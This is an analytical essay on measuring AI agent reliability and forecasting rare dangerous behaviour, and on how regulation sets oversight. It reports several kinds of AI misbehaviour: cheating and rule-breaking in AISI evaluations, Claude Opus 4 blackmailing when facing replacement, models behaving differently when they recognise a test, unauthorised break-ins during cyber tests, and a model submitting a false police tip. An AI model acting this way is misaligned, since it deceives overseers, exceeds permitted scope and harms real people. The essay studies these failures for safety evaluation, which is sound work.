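| 1 or 4 | 0 | 0.36 |
| 2 or 3 | 0 | 0.04 |

Four readers reported the mistake in the formula, and the ICML version and the dashboard now use the corrected one. The old scores still have a clear meaning, since each is the share of tasks on which all five runs had the same result. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan gave scores from 30% to 75% in *New Paper*, their own summary of the February results, so the agents had mixed results on 25% to 70% of the tasks.

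The corrected formula has weaknesses too. With five runs, it overstates the consistency of erratic agents. The erratic warehouse agent should score 0.04 but would average 0.23, because five runs often agree more than the underlying odds suggest. The score also depends on accuracy, although Rabanser and colleagues describe their metrics as independent of it. An agent with an average success rate of $a$ can't score below $(2a-1)^2$, so an agent that succeeds 99% of the time gets at least 0.96. Failing most of the time raises the minimum score as well. The least accurate agent on the dashboard succeeds on 16.7% of tasks, yet its outcome consistency of 0.80 is the fifth highest of the 15.

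### Did reliability really lag behind accuracy?

The agents tended to choose the same types of action on each run but in a different order. They coped well with broken tools but less well with new wording, though handling new wording seems more important for a system that takes instructions from people. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common rule violations.

Calibration has clearly improved in recent models, but discrimination has improved only on τ-bench. The most accurate agent on the dashboard, at 80.0%, has a discrimination score of 0.54, so its confidence is almost no help in identifying which tasks it got wrong.

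The Brier scores are worse than they look. An agent that always reported 50% confidence would score 0.75, and nine of the 15 agents score lower. An agent that succeeded on 80% of tasks and always reported 80% confidence would score 0.84, while the most accurate agent scores 0.81.

The study's main finding is that reliability rose more slowly than accuracy. On the dashboard, accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%, while overall reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. Accuracy jumped again when the team added the newest models. Reliability improved slightly on τ-bench, but GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors on GAIA.

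Part of this gap comes from the scales. The robustness metrics compare an agent with itself, so even the least accurate agent scores 0.92 for robustness and has little room to improve. The six most accurate agents are also the six most reliable, which makes it hard to treat reliability as a separate problem that better models don't reduce. The individual metrics are better evidence than the total. For example, the most accurate agent's discrimination score of 0.54 is a real weakness that the choice of scale doesn't explain.

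Rabanser and colleagues call their findings tentative. They note that if reliability kept rising at a constant rate, it would reach 100% in three years, but they expect the step from 99% to 99.9% to be as hard as the step from 90% to 99%. A reviewer on PREreview, a site for public reviews of new papers, questions the reliance on self-reported confidence, which can change with the wording of the request. The reviewer also notes that a language model judged how severe the violations were, and that nobody has established how reliable its judgments are.

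### Consistent and scattered errors

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, describe the difference between the steady and the erratic agent with a standard tool from statistics. They split a model's error into bias, which stays the same from run to run, and variance, which doesn't. For a task that an agent completes with probability $p$, one form of the split is

$$\underbrace{1-p}_{\text{error}}=\underbrace{(1-p)^2}_{\text{bias}^2}+\underbrace{p(1-p)}_{\text{variance}}$$

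They call the share of the error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". The steady agent's is 0%, because on the orders it fails, $p$ is 0 and the error is all bias. The erratic agent's error of 0.4 is 0.16 bias and 0.24 variance, so its error-incoherence is 60%.

A high error-incoherence doesn't mean that an agent is unpredictable overall, so an assessor also needs to know the agent's error. If the erratic agent improved until it completed 99% of orders of every kind, its error would fall from 0.4 to 0.01, but its error-incoherence would rise to 99%.

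Hägele and colleagues took at least 30 samples per question from Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. In every setting, error-incoherence rose with the length of the model's reasoning or the number of its actions. This is partly because models reason longer about hard questions. But even among answers to the same question, longer ones were more incoherent than shorter ones, with nearly the same accuracy. Larger Qwen3 models erred more consistently than smaller ones on easy questions, but on the hardest questions their errors were at least as scattered, though that trend was noisy.

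Averaging reduces errors that vary from one answer to the next. When the team averaged $E$ answers from o4-mini, the variance fell to about $1/E$ of its original size and the bias stayed the same. The warehouse owner could ask version D for five routes and compare them before any truck moves. But this wouldn't work for an emergency stop, and it wouldn't correct a mistake that the agent makes every time.

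Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI on complex work are likely to resemble industrial accidents more often than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. This conclusion goes somewhat beyond their evidence, because they measured error against known right answers, on tasks where they saw no serious gap between what training rewarded and what people wanted. They expect bias to dominate where such a gap exists. If version D started routing trucks past weak sensors to earn its reward, it might do so very consistently.

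### Forecasting success on a single task

In 2024 Lexin Zhou and colleagues reported in *Nature* that large language models of the time were not completely reliable in any range of easy questions. Larger models in the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families were more accurate overall but still failed on questions that people considered simple. They also declined fewer questions than smaller models and gave more wrong answers instead, and people checking those answers often accepted them. Those models are now obsolete, but the paper raised the question of whether anything predicts failure better than people's intuitions about difficulty.

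A year later, several of the same researchers proposed an answer in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025). They wrote 18 scales for what a question demands, such as logical reasoning, spatial reasoning, knowledge of social science, and how unusual the question is. Each scale starts at 0 and has no upper limit. They then used a language model to grade 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on every scale, and on how easily someone could guess the answer.

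The team tested 15 models on these questions, including GPT-4o and OpenAI's o1. A model's ability on a scale is roughly the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. Suppose version D has an ability of 2 in spatial reasoning and 4 in logical reasoning. It will probably fail on an order that demands level 4 in spatial reasoning, even if the logic is easy, and the assessor can predict this before the agent starts.

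The forecasts come from a simple classifier, trained separately for each model to predict success from the 19 grades. The results below are averages weighted towards the more accurate models.

| What the classifier had to predict | Discrimination | Average calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.01 |
| Questions from new tasks | 0.81 | 0.02 |
| Questions from new benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.04 |

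A forecaster who knew only a model's average accuracy would have a discrimination of 0.5. A LLaMA model trained directly on the text of the questions matched the simple classifier on familiar tasks, but its discrimination dropped to 0.79 on new tasks and much further on new benchmarks. Training it took 300 hours on a graphics processor, while the classifier took four seconds on an ordinary processor.

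This is the closest existing measure of unpredictability in the sense used here, because an assessor makes the forecast beforehand and can check it afterwards. The good calibration means the owner could estimate fairly well how many of next month's 1,000 orders would fail. Identifying which orders would fail is harder. With discrimination of 0.75, if one order that fails is paired with one that succeeds, the classifier ranks the failure as more likely to succeed in one pair out of four. That is too often for the owner to rely on it to decide which orders need no human check.

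On new benchmarks, the forecasts also lost more accuracy for reasoning models (0.05 to 0.11) than for the other models (0.01 to 0.06). Zhou and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to gaps in the data, including a shortage of questions hard enough to challenge the best models. Few of the benchmarks involved an agent that acts and adapts, so nobody knows yet how well the method would work for version D.

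### Easy questions, asked sixteen times

The problem with easy questions has shrunk since 2024, but it hasn't gone away. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 recent models on 544 questions that most people can answer, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four, in which names, order or layout vary but the task stays the same. Each model answered every question six times.

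The strictest score is the probability that 16 randomly chosen answers, four to each of the four questions in a family, are all correct. If one of a model's six answers to a question is wrong, only 5 of the 15 possible sets of four avoid the mistake, so the score for that family can't exceed one third. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try but averaged 85.8% on the strictest score.

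| Model | One try | At least one of four tries right | All four tries right | All 16 answers in a family right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 95.3% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 83.6% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

The gap between the two middle columns separates steady failures from erratic ones. For GPT-6.2 Astra the gap is only 0.4 points, so it nearly always gets a question right every time or wrong every time, much like the steady warehouse agent. For Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite the gap is 31 points. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall on the strict score came from questions that a model failed on all six tries, and the rest from questions with mixed results.

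Steady failures should be easier to manage, but only if they form recognisable groups of tasks that the owner can give to someone else. Here they mostly didn't. Among the 12 best models, in 61% to 85% of the families with any failure, the model had trouble with exactly one question and answered the other three correctly every time. This is as if the steady agent always mishandled orders for bay 12 but never those for bays 11 and 13. Its behaviour would be perfectly repeatable, but nobody could have predicted the failure from the neighbouring bays.

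Human judgement about difficulty didn't help either. Across 19 types of question, models tended to do better on the types people found harder (a correlation of −0.64). People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always solved, and did well at counting objects, which was among the models' weakest areas. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the models' wrong answers. A second model would also be a poor safeguard, because different models often fail on the same question. In one family of four questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same one, while the other three caused few failures.

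The results overstate how often models fail on easy questions in general. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of several earlier models had got wrong at least once. They also counted refusals as failures, which lowered Claude Opus 5.5's strict score by 4.4 points. The test consists of single questions without tools, so it does not measure how small errors add up over an hour of an agent's work.

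More reasoning effort improved some scores much more than others. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high lifted its strict score on mathematical and rule-following questions from 55.1% to 97.5%, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision. An assessor therefore has to test a model at the effort setting the owner will use.

### Agents that cheat

All the measures so far concern whether a model succeeds, but an agent can succeed in a way its users have forbidden, for example by finding an answer key.

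The share of runs in which an agent cheats measures its tendency to cheat more than its unpredictability. An agent that cheated in every run would be entirely predictable, and its owner would not use it. Cheating in one run out of 100 would be harder to plan for, because the owner couldn't tell in advance which run it would be.

AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, measured cheating in its own evaluations. It counts a run as cheating if the model leaves the permitted scope or does something the rules explicitly prohibit. Nobody instructed the models to cheat. A language model checked the full record of reasoning and actions in each run. It may miss some cases, so AISI treats the figures as lower bounds. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about prohibited actions but took them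 anyway, while Claude Mythos Preview recognised the rules but made exceptions for itself.

The Princeton team also found cheating. Some of its agents had access to a folder containing GAIA's answers, and many went to websites that host copies of the benchmark. The team has since blocked these routes. Before then, a looked-up answer could count as a success, and an agent that looked it up every time would also have appeared consistent.

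### Improving a score without becoming safer

If a measure decides how much oversight a system gets, its developer has a reason to improve the score with the least effort. The table compares the kinds of unpredictability each measure captures, the evidence that it carries over to new tasks, and what a developer could do to improve the score this way. The last column is a judgement, and nobody has shown that any developer does this.

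| Measure | What it captures | Evidence on new tasks | A way to improve it without added safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome consistency | Random variation between runs | Scores for the same agent differ between GAIA and τ-bench | Store the first answer and repeat it |
| Robustness to rewording | Small input changes | Several models did much worse on GAIA than on τ-bench | Train on the test's style of rewording |
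| Calibration of the agent's confidence | How well the agent forecasts its own success rate | Better in recent models on both benchmarks | Report the average success rate for every task |
| Error-incoherence | Random variation, as a share of all error | Rose with length of reasoning in every setting tried | Make the same mistake every time |
| Forecasts from task demands | Which tasks will fail, including some unlike the training data | Discrimination falls from 0.84 to 0.75 | Refuse every demanding task, which may really be safer |
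| Humanity's First Exam | Random variation and small input changes together | Covers single questions only | Train on similar puzzles |
| Cheating rate, as AISI measures it | Unwanted aims, in situations the testers thought of | Covers AISI's own evaluations only | Train the model to cheat less visibly |

Some of these tricks are easy to catch. An agent that repeats stored answers will do badly when someone rewords the instruction, and one that always reports the same confidence will have a discrimination of 0.5. Kelly and colleagues keep 432 of their 544 questions private, so developers can't train on them directly. Refusal is harder to deal with. An agent that declined every task and reported 0% confidence would score 1 for outcome consistency, calibration, the Brier score and compliance, so an assessor has to read these scores alongside accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues warn that metrics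 can be gamed, and that an agent could be consistent, robust and well calibrated while pursuing goals its user doesn't share.

The table covers neither opacity nor change after deployment. An owner can repeat a test after every update, but none of the scores can be used to predict what an update will do. Opacity matters here mainly because it makes assessors rely on these measures. If engineers could read an agent's plans from its parameters, they would have less need to run it five times and count the results.

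Test results may also depend on details of the test. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that the ranking of agents can change with the sample of tasks, the mix of difficulties and the choice of judge. An owner comparing two agents for version D should therefore run both on a sample of the warehouse's own orders. This would also show how each agent fails on the work it will do.

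Even a very good score would not give an assessor the kind of failure rate that an integrity level requires, as Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge. In classical engineering, reliability is the probability of working without failure for a stated time under stated conditions. Calculating it requires a definition of failure, an operational profile and a fixed set of conditions, and they argue that none of these yet exists for general-purpose agents. The warehouse owner could supply all three for a narrow enough job, but would then need many more runs. Five runs of each GAIA task come to 825 for one agent. Even if all of them succeeded and counted as independent trials, they would only support a claim that the agent fails at most about once in 275 runs.

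## Can rare dangerous behaviour be forecast before release?

A claim of at most one failure in 275 runs might satisfy the warehouse owner, but a service that answers a billion requests a day could stay within that limit and still fail 3.6 million times daily. Developers of frontier models work at about that scale, and the behaviour they fear most is far rarer than one in 275.

Suppose the model behind version D has one chance in ten million of giving a dangerous answer to any request, such as usable instructions for making a poison. A test of 10,000 requests has a 0.1% chance of turning up such an answer, and a test of a million has a chance of about 10%. In service, the model would give about 100 dangerous answers a day, the first on average 14 minutes after release. To rule out a rate this high, testers would need about 30 million failure-free trials. The average score wouldn't reveal the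 danger, because a model that is right 97% of the time scores the same whether or not one answer in ten million is dangerous.

At 1,000 orders a day, the warehouse owner would get one dangerous answer in about 27 years, and so would probably never notice the problem. Only the supplier has enough traffic to see the behaviour regularly.

*Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of part of Anthropic's system card (its safety report) for the model Claude Mythos Preview, includes some very low rates from the company's monitoring. Clearly dishonest behaviour occurred in fewer than 0.0002% of completions, and attempts to get round restrictions in fewer than 0.01%. At a billion completions a day, these rates would still allow up to 2,000 and 100,000 cases a day respectively. They were also measured when the model was already in use.

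A rate of one in ten million can arise in different ways. Every request might carry the same tiny chance of a dangerous answer. Or one request in ten million might produce a dangerous answer every time, in which case anyone who finds that request can repeat it at will. Or one request in 1,000 might produce a dangerous answer once in 10,000 tries. All three give 100 dangerous answers a day, but testers are much more likely to detect the third, because a test of a few thousand requests will include some of the risky ones.

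### Extrapolating from the worst queries

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of whom worked at Anthropic, built a forecasting method on this idea in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. They measure each query's elicitation probability, the chance that an answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. An ordinary test marks only one answer per query as safe or unsafe, so a query that goes wrong once in 10,000 tries usually looks the same as one that never does. A tester can estimate the elicitation probability by sampling many answers. If the behaviour is producing one specific sentence, multiplying the probabilities that the model assigns to each successive word takes less computation.

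Most of the risk usually comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities. Let $Q(n)$ be the level that only one query in $n$ exceeds. With 1,000 test queries, a tester can read off $Q(100)$ and $Q(1{,}000)$ roughly, but not $Q(100{,}000)$. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the worst flood in a century, suggests how to continue the curve. Under fairly general conditions, the top end of a distribution follows one of three standard shapes. Jones and colleagues assume the one named after Emil Gumbel, applied to the score $-\ln(-\ln p)$, where $p$ is the elicitation probability. This gives

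$$-\ln Q(n)=K\,n^{-c}$$

They find the constants $K$ and $c$ by fitting a straight line to the ten highest scores in the test.

In practice, each tenfold increase in queries shrinks the exponent of the probability by the same fraction. For example, if the worst query in 100 had a probability of $10^{-8}$ and the worst in 1,000 had $10^{-6}$, the exponent would shrink by a quarter, from 8 to 6, and by another quarter with each further tenfold increase.

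| Number of queries | Exponent | Probability for the worst query | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8 | 1 in 100 million | Measured |
| 1,000 | 6 | 1 in a million | Measured |
| 10,000 | 4.5 | 1 in 32,000 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 3.4 | 1 in 2,400 | Forecast |
| 1 million | 2.5 | 1 in 340 | Forecast |
| 1 billion | 1.1 | 1 in 12 | Forecast |

Every test query was very unlikely to produce the behaviour, yet the forecast is that a billion queries would include one that produces it about once in 12 tries. The forecast is also sensitive to small errors in the test. If the worst query in 1,000 had a 1 in 2.5 million probability of producing the behaviour, the forecast for 100,000 queries would drop to 1 in 12,500, about a fifth of the figure in the table.

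To check the method, the team had a language model write 100,000 queries asking for instructions about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 of these queries and compared them with the results on up to 90,000 others. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the untuned versions of both. In a second experiment, they varied the system prompt, the standing instructions that a business gives a model, and asked multiple-choice questions in which one answer was misaligned, such as seeking power or resisting shutdown. The baseline fits a bell curve to all the scores, while the team's method fits a line to the ten highest. An error of 1 means a forecast is wrong by a factor of ten.

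| Forecast | Average error | Baseline's error |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability among the later queries | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a chosen probability | 0.76–0.84 | 3.31–4.04 |
| Chance of at least one dangerous answer, from 1,000 test queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Share of system prompts that lead to a misaligned choice | 1.05 | 4.10 |

The first row shows that forecasts of the worst query were wrong by a factor of about 50 on average. Jones and colleagues report that 72% of these forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% were wrong by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. Many of these large errors probably have no practical effect because the probabilities involved are so small, since the average absolute errors were all below 0.02. When the team used about 900 queries to forecast 90,000, the share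 within a factor of ten rose to 86%.

The direction of the errors also matters for safety. The method underestimated the worst query 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline. An assessor would prefer the method because it usually errs on the side of caution, but 34% is still a high rate of underestimation for a claim about poison.

Jones and colleagues tested extrapolation over at most three orders of magnitude, but going from 1,000 test queries to a billion requests takes six. They expect the same line to continue, but nobody has checked, because generating billions of queries is too expensive. I'm fairly sceptical that it continues that far, because the line describes more extreme versions of the queries in the test. Suppose one query in 50,000 contains an odd phrase that triggers the behaviour every time. A test of 1,000 queries has a 2% chance of including the phrase. If it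 doesn't, the ten highest scores will show no trace of it, but 100,000 queries will probably contain it at least once.

Jones and colleagues also assume that later queries come from the same source as the test queries. Users often break this assumption. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.6 wrote mustard gas instructions in an Excel spreadsheet*, Anthropic found that some kinds of misuse occurred when the model operated ordinary desktop software but were absent or much rarer in text conversations. A forecast based on text conversations would have underestimated these kinds of misuse in desktop software, however good its statistics.

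### Outputs as rare as one in a billion

A separate line of research estimates much lower probabilities, but only in very small models. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, estimated how often transformers with one, two or four layers would output a particular next word given random text of a defined kind. The models always output their most likely word, so only the inputs are random, as in Pai's failure formula for a frozen network. To measure the true probabilities, they ran 4.3 billion random inputs through each model. They then allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs and tested it on words with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000.

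One family of methods, importance sampling, draws inputs that are more likely to trigger the output and then corrects for the oversampling. If a word appears for one input in a million, 65,536 ordinary runs will probably never produce it. If the tester makes the triggering inputs 10,000 times as common, the word should appear about 655 times in the same number of runs. Counting each appearance as one ten-thousandth gives the right rate, one in a million. The method fails if the search never finds a triggering input, which is most likely for the rarest outputs.

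The other family of methods records the model's activations, the numbers inside the network, just before the output, and doesn't need to find an input that produces the target word. The most elaborate version splits each record into a part that pushes towards the target word and a remainder, then combines every first part with every remainder. This turns 65,536 records into 4.3 billion artificial ones. The estimate is correct only if the two parts are independent, the same assumption that made 12 images of one sign look like 12 separate chances to see it. Importance sampling did better overall, and both families beat ordinary sampling. Wu and Hilton still want to improve the activation-based methods because they might work where a search fails.

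Parulekar and Liu (2026) continue this work in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*. They point out a weakness in Wu and Hilton's comparison, which adjusted each method's estimates using the true probabilities, which a real assessor wouldn't have. They propose a score that needs no such adjustment, and a new method that estimates the probability of a rare event in stages. For example, it would split an event with a probability of one in 100 million into eight successive steps, each with a probability of one in ten, which is high enough to measure.

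Their method was more accurate in two of the three small models and nearly tied in the third when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally. When underestimates were penalised much more heavily, the older recombination method often did better because it tends to overestimate. Wu and Hilton's own scoring formula gives a penalty of $r-\ln r-1$, where $r$ is the true probability divided by the estimate. The penalty is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high. A method that tends to overestimate risk may therefore be better for assessing dangerous behaviour, even if it is less accurate.

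These methods can't yet be applied to version D. They need an exact description of the input distribution, which nobody has for people's requests. They also need an event as simple as one next word, and a dangerous plan can take thousands of forms. Jones and colleagues studied models in real use and behaviour that people worry about, so I'd give their method more weight in a release decision despite its shorter reach.

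### Predicting abilities before training

All these methods need a finished model to test. Developers would also like to know what a model will be able to do before they spend months training it, partly so they can prepare safeguards.

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues argued that some abilities cannot be predicted by extrapolating from smaller models. They called these abilities emergent, meaning that smaller models lack them and larger models have them. In one of their examples, versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 13 billion parameters scored close to zero on simple arithmetic with two- and three-digit numbers, while the 13-billion-parameter version scored much higher.

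Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023 that the choice of metric creates many of these jumps. Suppose a task has ten steps and a model gets each step right with probability $s$. If the test gives credit only when all ten steps are right, the score is $s^{10}$.

| Chance of getting one step right | Score on the whole task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 90% | 35% |
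| 99% | 90% |

The model improves steadily in the left column, but in the right column its score appears to stay near zero and then jump. On BIG-bench, a large collection of tasks, Schaeffer and colleagues found that more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two metrics, neither of which gives partial credit. GPT-3's arithmetic also improved gradually when they measured it with smoother metrics.

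I think the reply is right about the cause of many jumps, but it solves less of the safety problem than it seems to. An assessor often cares about the right column, because a cyberattack that needs ten steps succeeds only if all ten work. The danger therefore does arrive suddenly, even if the underlying skill grew smoothly. To forecast it, someone has to identify the steps and test weaker models on each one, which is feasible only for abilities people have already thought of.

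Developers can forecast some measures of a model's performance well. In 2023 OpenAI reported that it had forecast GPT-4's final loss, its average error in predicting text, from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. It also forecast GPT-4's pass rate on a set of programming problems, but said that some abilities remained hard to predict. In 2024 Meta forecast its largest Llama 3 model's score on a science test by extrapolating over a ten-thousandfold increase in computing power, and slightly underestimated it. Both companies chose which forecasts to publish. In 2025 Nicholas Lourie and colleagues reviewed published data on many tasks and found that performance followed a predictable curve in only 39% of cases.

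A forecast of loss also leaves out the considerable changes developers make to a model's behaviour after the main training, and the tools they give it. PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* quotes the company's July 2026 statement that it tests a model before release "precisely because we don't yet know what it is capable of". Anthropic was defending its tests, but the statement fairly describes how far prediction has got.

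### When the model recognises the test

The statistics so far depend on the assumption that a model treats a test query like a real one. Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, undermines that assumption.

In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues measured how well models can recognise tests, using 1,000 prompts and records of conversations, some from tests and some from real use. Gemini 2.5 Pro told them apart with a discrimination score of 0.83, where 0.5 is guessing, and the human comparison group scored 0.92. Other studies suggest that recognising a test often changes a model's behaviour a lot. In a 2025 experiment by Anthropic, models worked at a fictional company and learned that someone there planned to replace them. Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 55.1% of the runs in which it said it believed the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it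 said it was probably in a test.

If a model recognises nine tests out of ten and behaves as Claude Opus 4 did, testers will measure a blackmail rate of about 11%, though the rate in a real situation of the same kind would be 55%. Running more tests will make the testers more certain of 11% without correcting the error. An extreme-value forecast has the same problem, because the ten highest scores it is based on may all be too low.

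The blackmail figures show a correlation, and something else about a run might have influenced both the model's belief and its choice. Anthropic's September 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 has more direct evidence. In about 13% of the conversations produced by an automated auditor, the model said it might be in a test. When researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with this suspicion, misaligned behaviour increased in some of the tests. By February 2026, Apollo Research, an outside testing group, had seen so much awareness of being tested in Claude Opus 4.6 that it didn't expect to learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments.

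What a model writes down is also only a lower limit, because it can recognise a test without mentioning it.

Developers can make tests more closely resemble real use by building them from real requests. In late 2025, OpenAI described a method that removes identifying details from old conversations and has a new model answer them. This is probably the best remedy for a chatbot. It is harder for version D, because a new agent may call different tools from the old one, and someone then has to invent those tools' replies.

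Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models got into the systems of outside organisations. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. A belief that this was a simulation, where nobody could be hurt, can't be the whole explanation. When Anthropic edited one record to make it clearer that the situation was not a simulation, Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm and still took offensive actions. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling the model to carry out a cyberattack.

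### A false tip and a late discovery

On 9 October 2026, Anthropic published a report on actions it had not intended its models to take. Anderson's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), written for the Associated Press, describes the best-known case. Anthropic had asked Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, to make up example tasks on randomly selected webpages and carry them out. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the instructions, which barred Claude from signing in, opening accounts, giving personal details, buying things and sending anything destructive, but "did not rule out form submissions". The testers evidently expected the tasks to be harmless practice.

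On 18 July the model reached a Philadelphia police page with a witness form for an unsolved murder. It wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the street named on the page, but the page contained no description of the killer.

| Date | Event | Days since the tip |
|---|---|---|
| 18 July | Claude submits the tip | 0 |
| 28 September | Anthropic finds it in its own test logs | 72 |
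| 7 October | Anthropic tells the police | 81 |
| 9 October | Anthropic publishes its report | 83 |

Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) gives the date of discovery, and CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) reports when the police learned of it. The police called the delay "unacceptable".

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts this and similar cases into four categories. Some involved federal, state and local agency websites, and the company judges that the cases had "minimal real-world impact". That seems accurate for the tip, but partly because the police system treated the message as spam, so no detective spent time on it. No Anthropic safeguard limited the harm.

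The team could have used Jones and colleagues' method to estimate how often Claude invents a witness statement. Making a copy of the page, running the model on it a few hundred times and checking each answer would have taken little effort. But somebody first had to think of looking for false witness statements, and the list of forbidden actions suggests that nobody had. Slow discovery also does much more harm at scale. A behaviour that occurs 100 times a day will occur 7,200 times if it goes unnoticed for 72 days.

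The break-ins took even longer to find. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests and found three break-ins. In August, while preparing files for an outside evaluator, the company discovered that the search had missed some records that also involved internet access, and these contained a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records of many kinds. An automated scan picked out 9.2 million of these for Claude to review, and Claude found nothing else as serious.

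Four cases in 481 million is a rate of one in 120 million, and three in 141,000 is one in 47,000. AISI saw a far higher rate when it gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access and without the usual cyber safeguards. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the permitted scope in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. That is 21%, though with so few runs the true rate could plausibly be from 11% to 35%. In July, OpenAI agents had also broken into an outside company's systems during a cybersecurity test.

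These rates don't all measure the same behaviour, but they suggest that dangerous behaviour may often be rare because the situations that prompt it are rare, not because the model seldom responds to them that way. An average over all of a model's work will look reassuring but understate the risk for a customer whose work consists mostly of those situations. A developer who wants useful forecasts has to make a separate one for each kind of use, much as Herd and colleagues divide a car's operating domain, and update them when customers find new uses.

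Anthropic has tried to shorten the delay with a classifier that monitors tests as they run, described in its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. If a model tries to break out of its test environment or unexpectedly gains internet access, the classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Detecting those behaviours should now take seconds instead of months. The false tip involved neither behaviour, because Claude was supposed to have internet access and had simply filled in a form. Anthropic responded to that case with a cruder measure, switching off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

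## What decides the amount of oversight for advanced AI today?

Lawmakers mostly decide how much oversight a frontier model gets based on facts such as how much computing went into training it and how much revenue its developer has. Developers rely on tests for dangerous capabilities. Forecasts of rare behaviour, which are harder to establish than the facts lawmakers use, play almost no part.

### Counting operations in the EU

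The EU's AI Act regulates most AI according to its use. The European Commission's overview page, *AI Act*, describes four levels of risk, from banned practices such as social scoring, through high-risk uses such as sorting job applications, to uses with little or no risk. The Commission cites opacity as a reason for having rules, because it is often impossible to find out why an AI system made a decision, but being opaque doesn't move a system to a higher risk level.

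A scheme based on use doesn't work well for a general-purpose model, because its developer can't list all its uses. The Act therefore has separate rules for these models, and the heaviest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". A model is in this class if it has high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. These are hard to test for directly, so under Article 51 a model is presumed to have them if its training took more than $10^{25}$ floating-point operations (single additions or multiplications).

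A developer can estimate the number before training starts. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each word piece in the data, so

$$C\approx 6ND$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of word pieces. A model with 100 billion parameters crosses the threshold after about 17 trillion word pieces. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, with 405 billion parameters and about 15.6 trillion word pieces, took about $3.8\times10^{25}$ operations. Version B's pedestrian detector is tiny by comparison. If each of its 200,000 images costs 30 billion operations and training goes through them 100 times, the total is $6\times10^{17}$, about 17 million times below the threshold, though one of its mistakes could kill someone.

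The threshold only creates a presumption. A developer that crosses it must notify the Commission within two weeks, but may argue that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. Annex XIII of the Act lists the criteria:

- the number of parameters, the data and the training compute
- the kinds of input and output
- benchmark results, including how autonomous and adaptable the model is and what tools it can use
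- the number of users, with a presumption of high impact at 10,000 registered business users in the EU

Autonomy and adaptability come closest to unpredictability, but no criterion concerns how well anyone can foresee what the model will do.

Developers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them, including with adversarial tests. They must also reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. They can show compliance by following the Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta declined. Under its safety and security chapter, signatories must always examine four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For each, they define tiers of risk based at least partly on the model's capabilities, and decide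 before release whether the model's risk is acceptable.

The code does give uncertainty some weight at this stage. Signatories have to leave a safety margin that reflects the limits of their assessments. For example, testers may have failed to bring out a model's full abilities, or similar assessments may have a poor record of accuracy. Signatories also have to run open-ended tests for unexpected behaviour. A developer can do less for a model that is at least as safe as one it has already assessed and knows well. Developers therefore have to do more when they are less able to predict a model's behaviour, but only if the model is already in the systemic-risk class. The code doesn't fix the size of the safety margin, so two companies with equally weak tests could leave very different margins.

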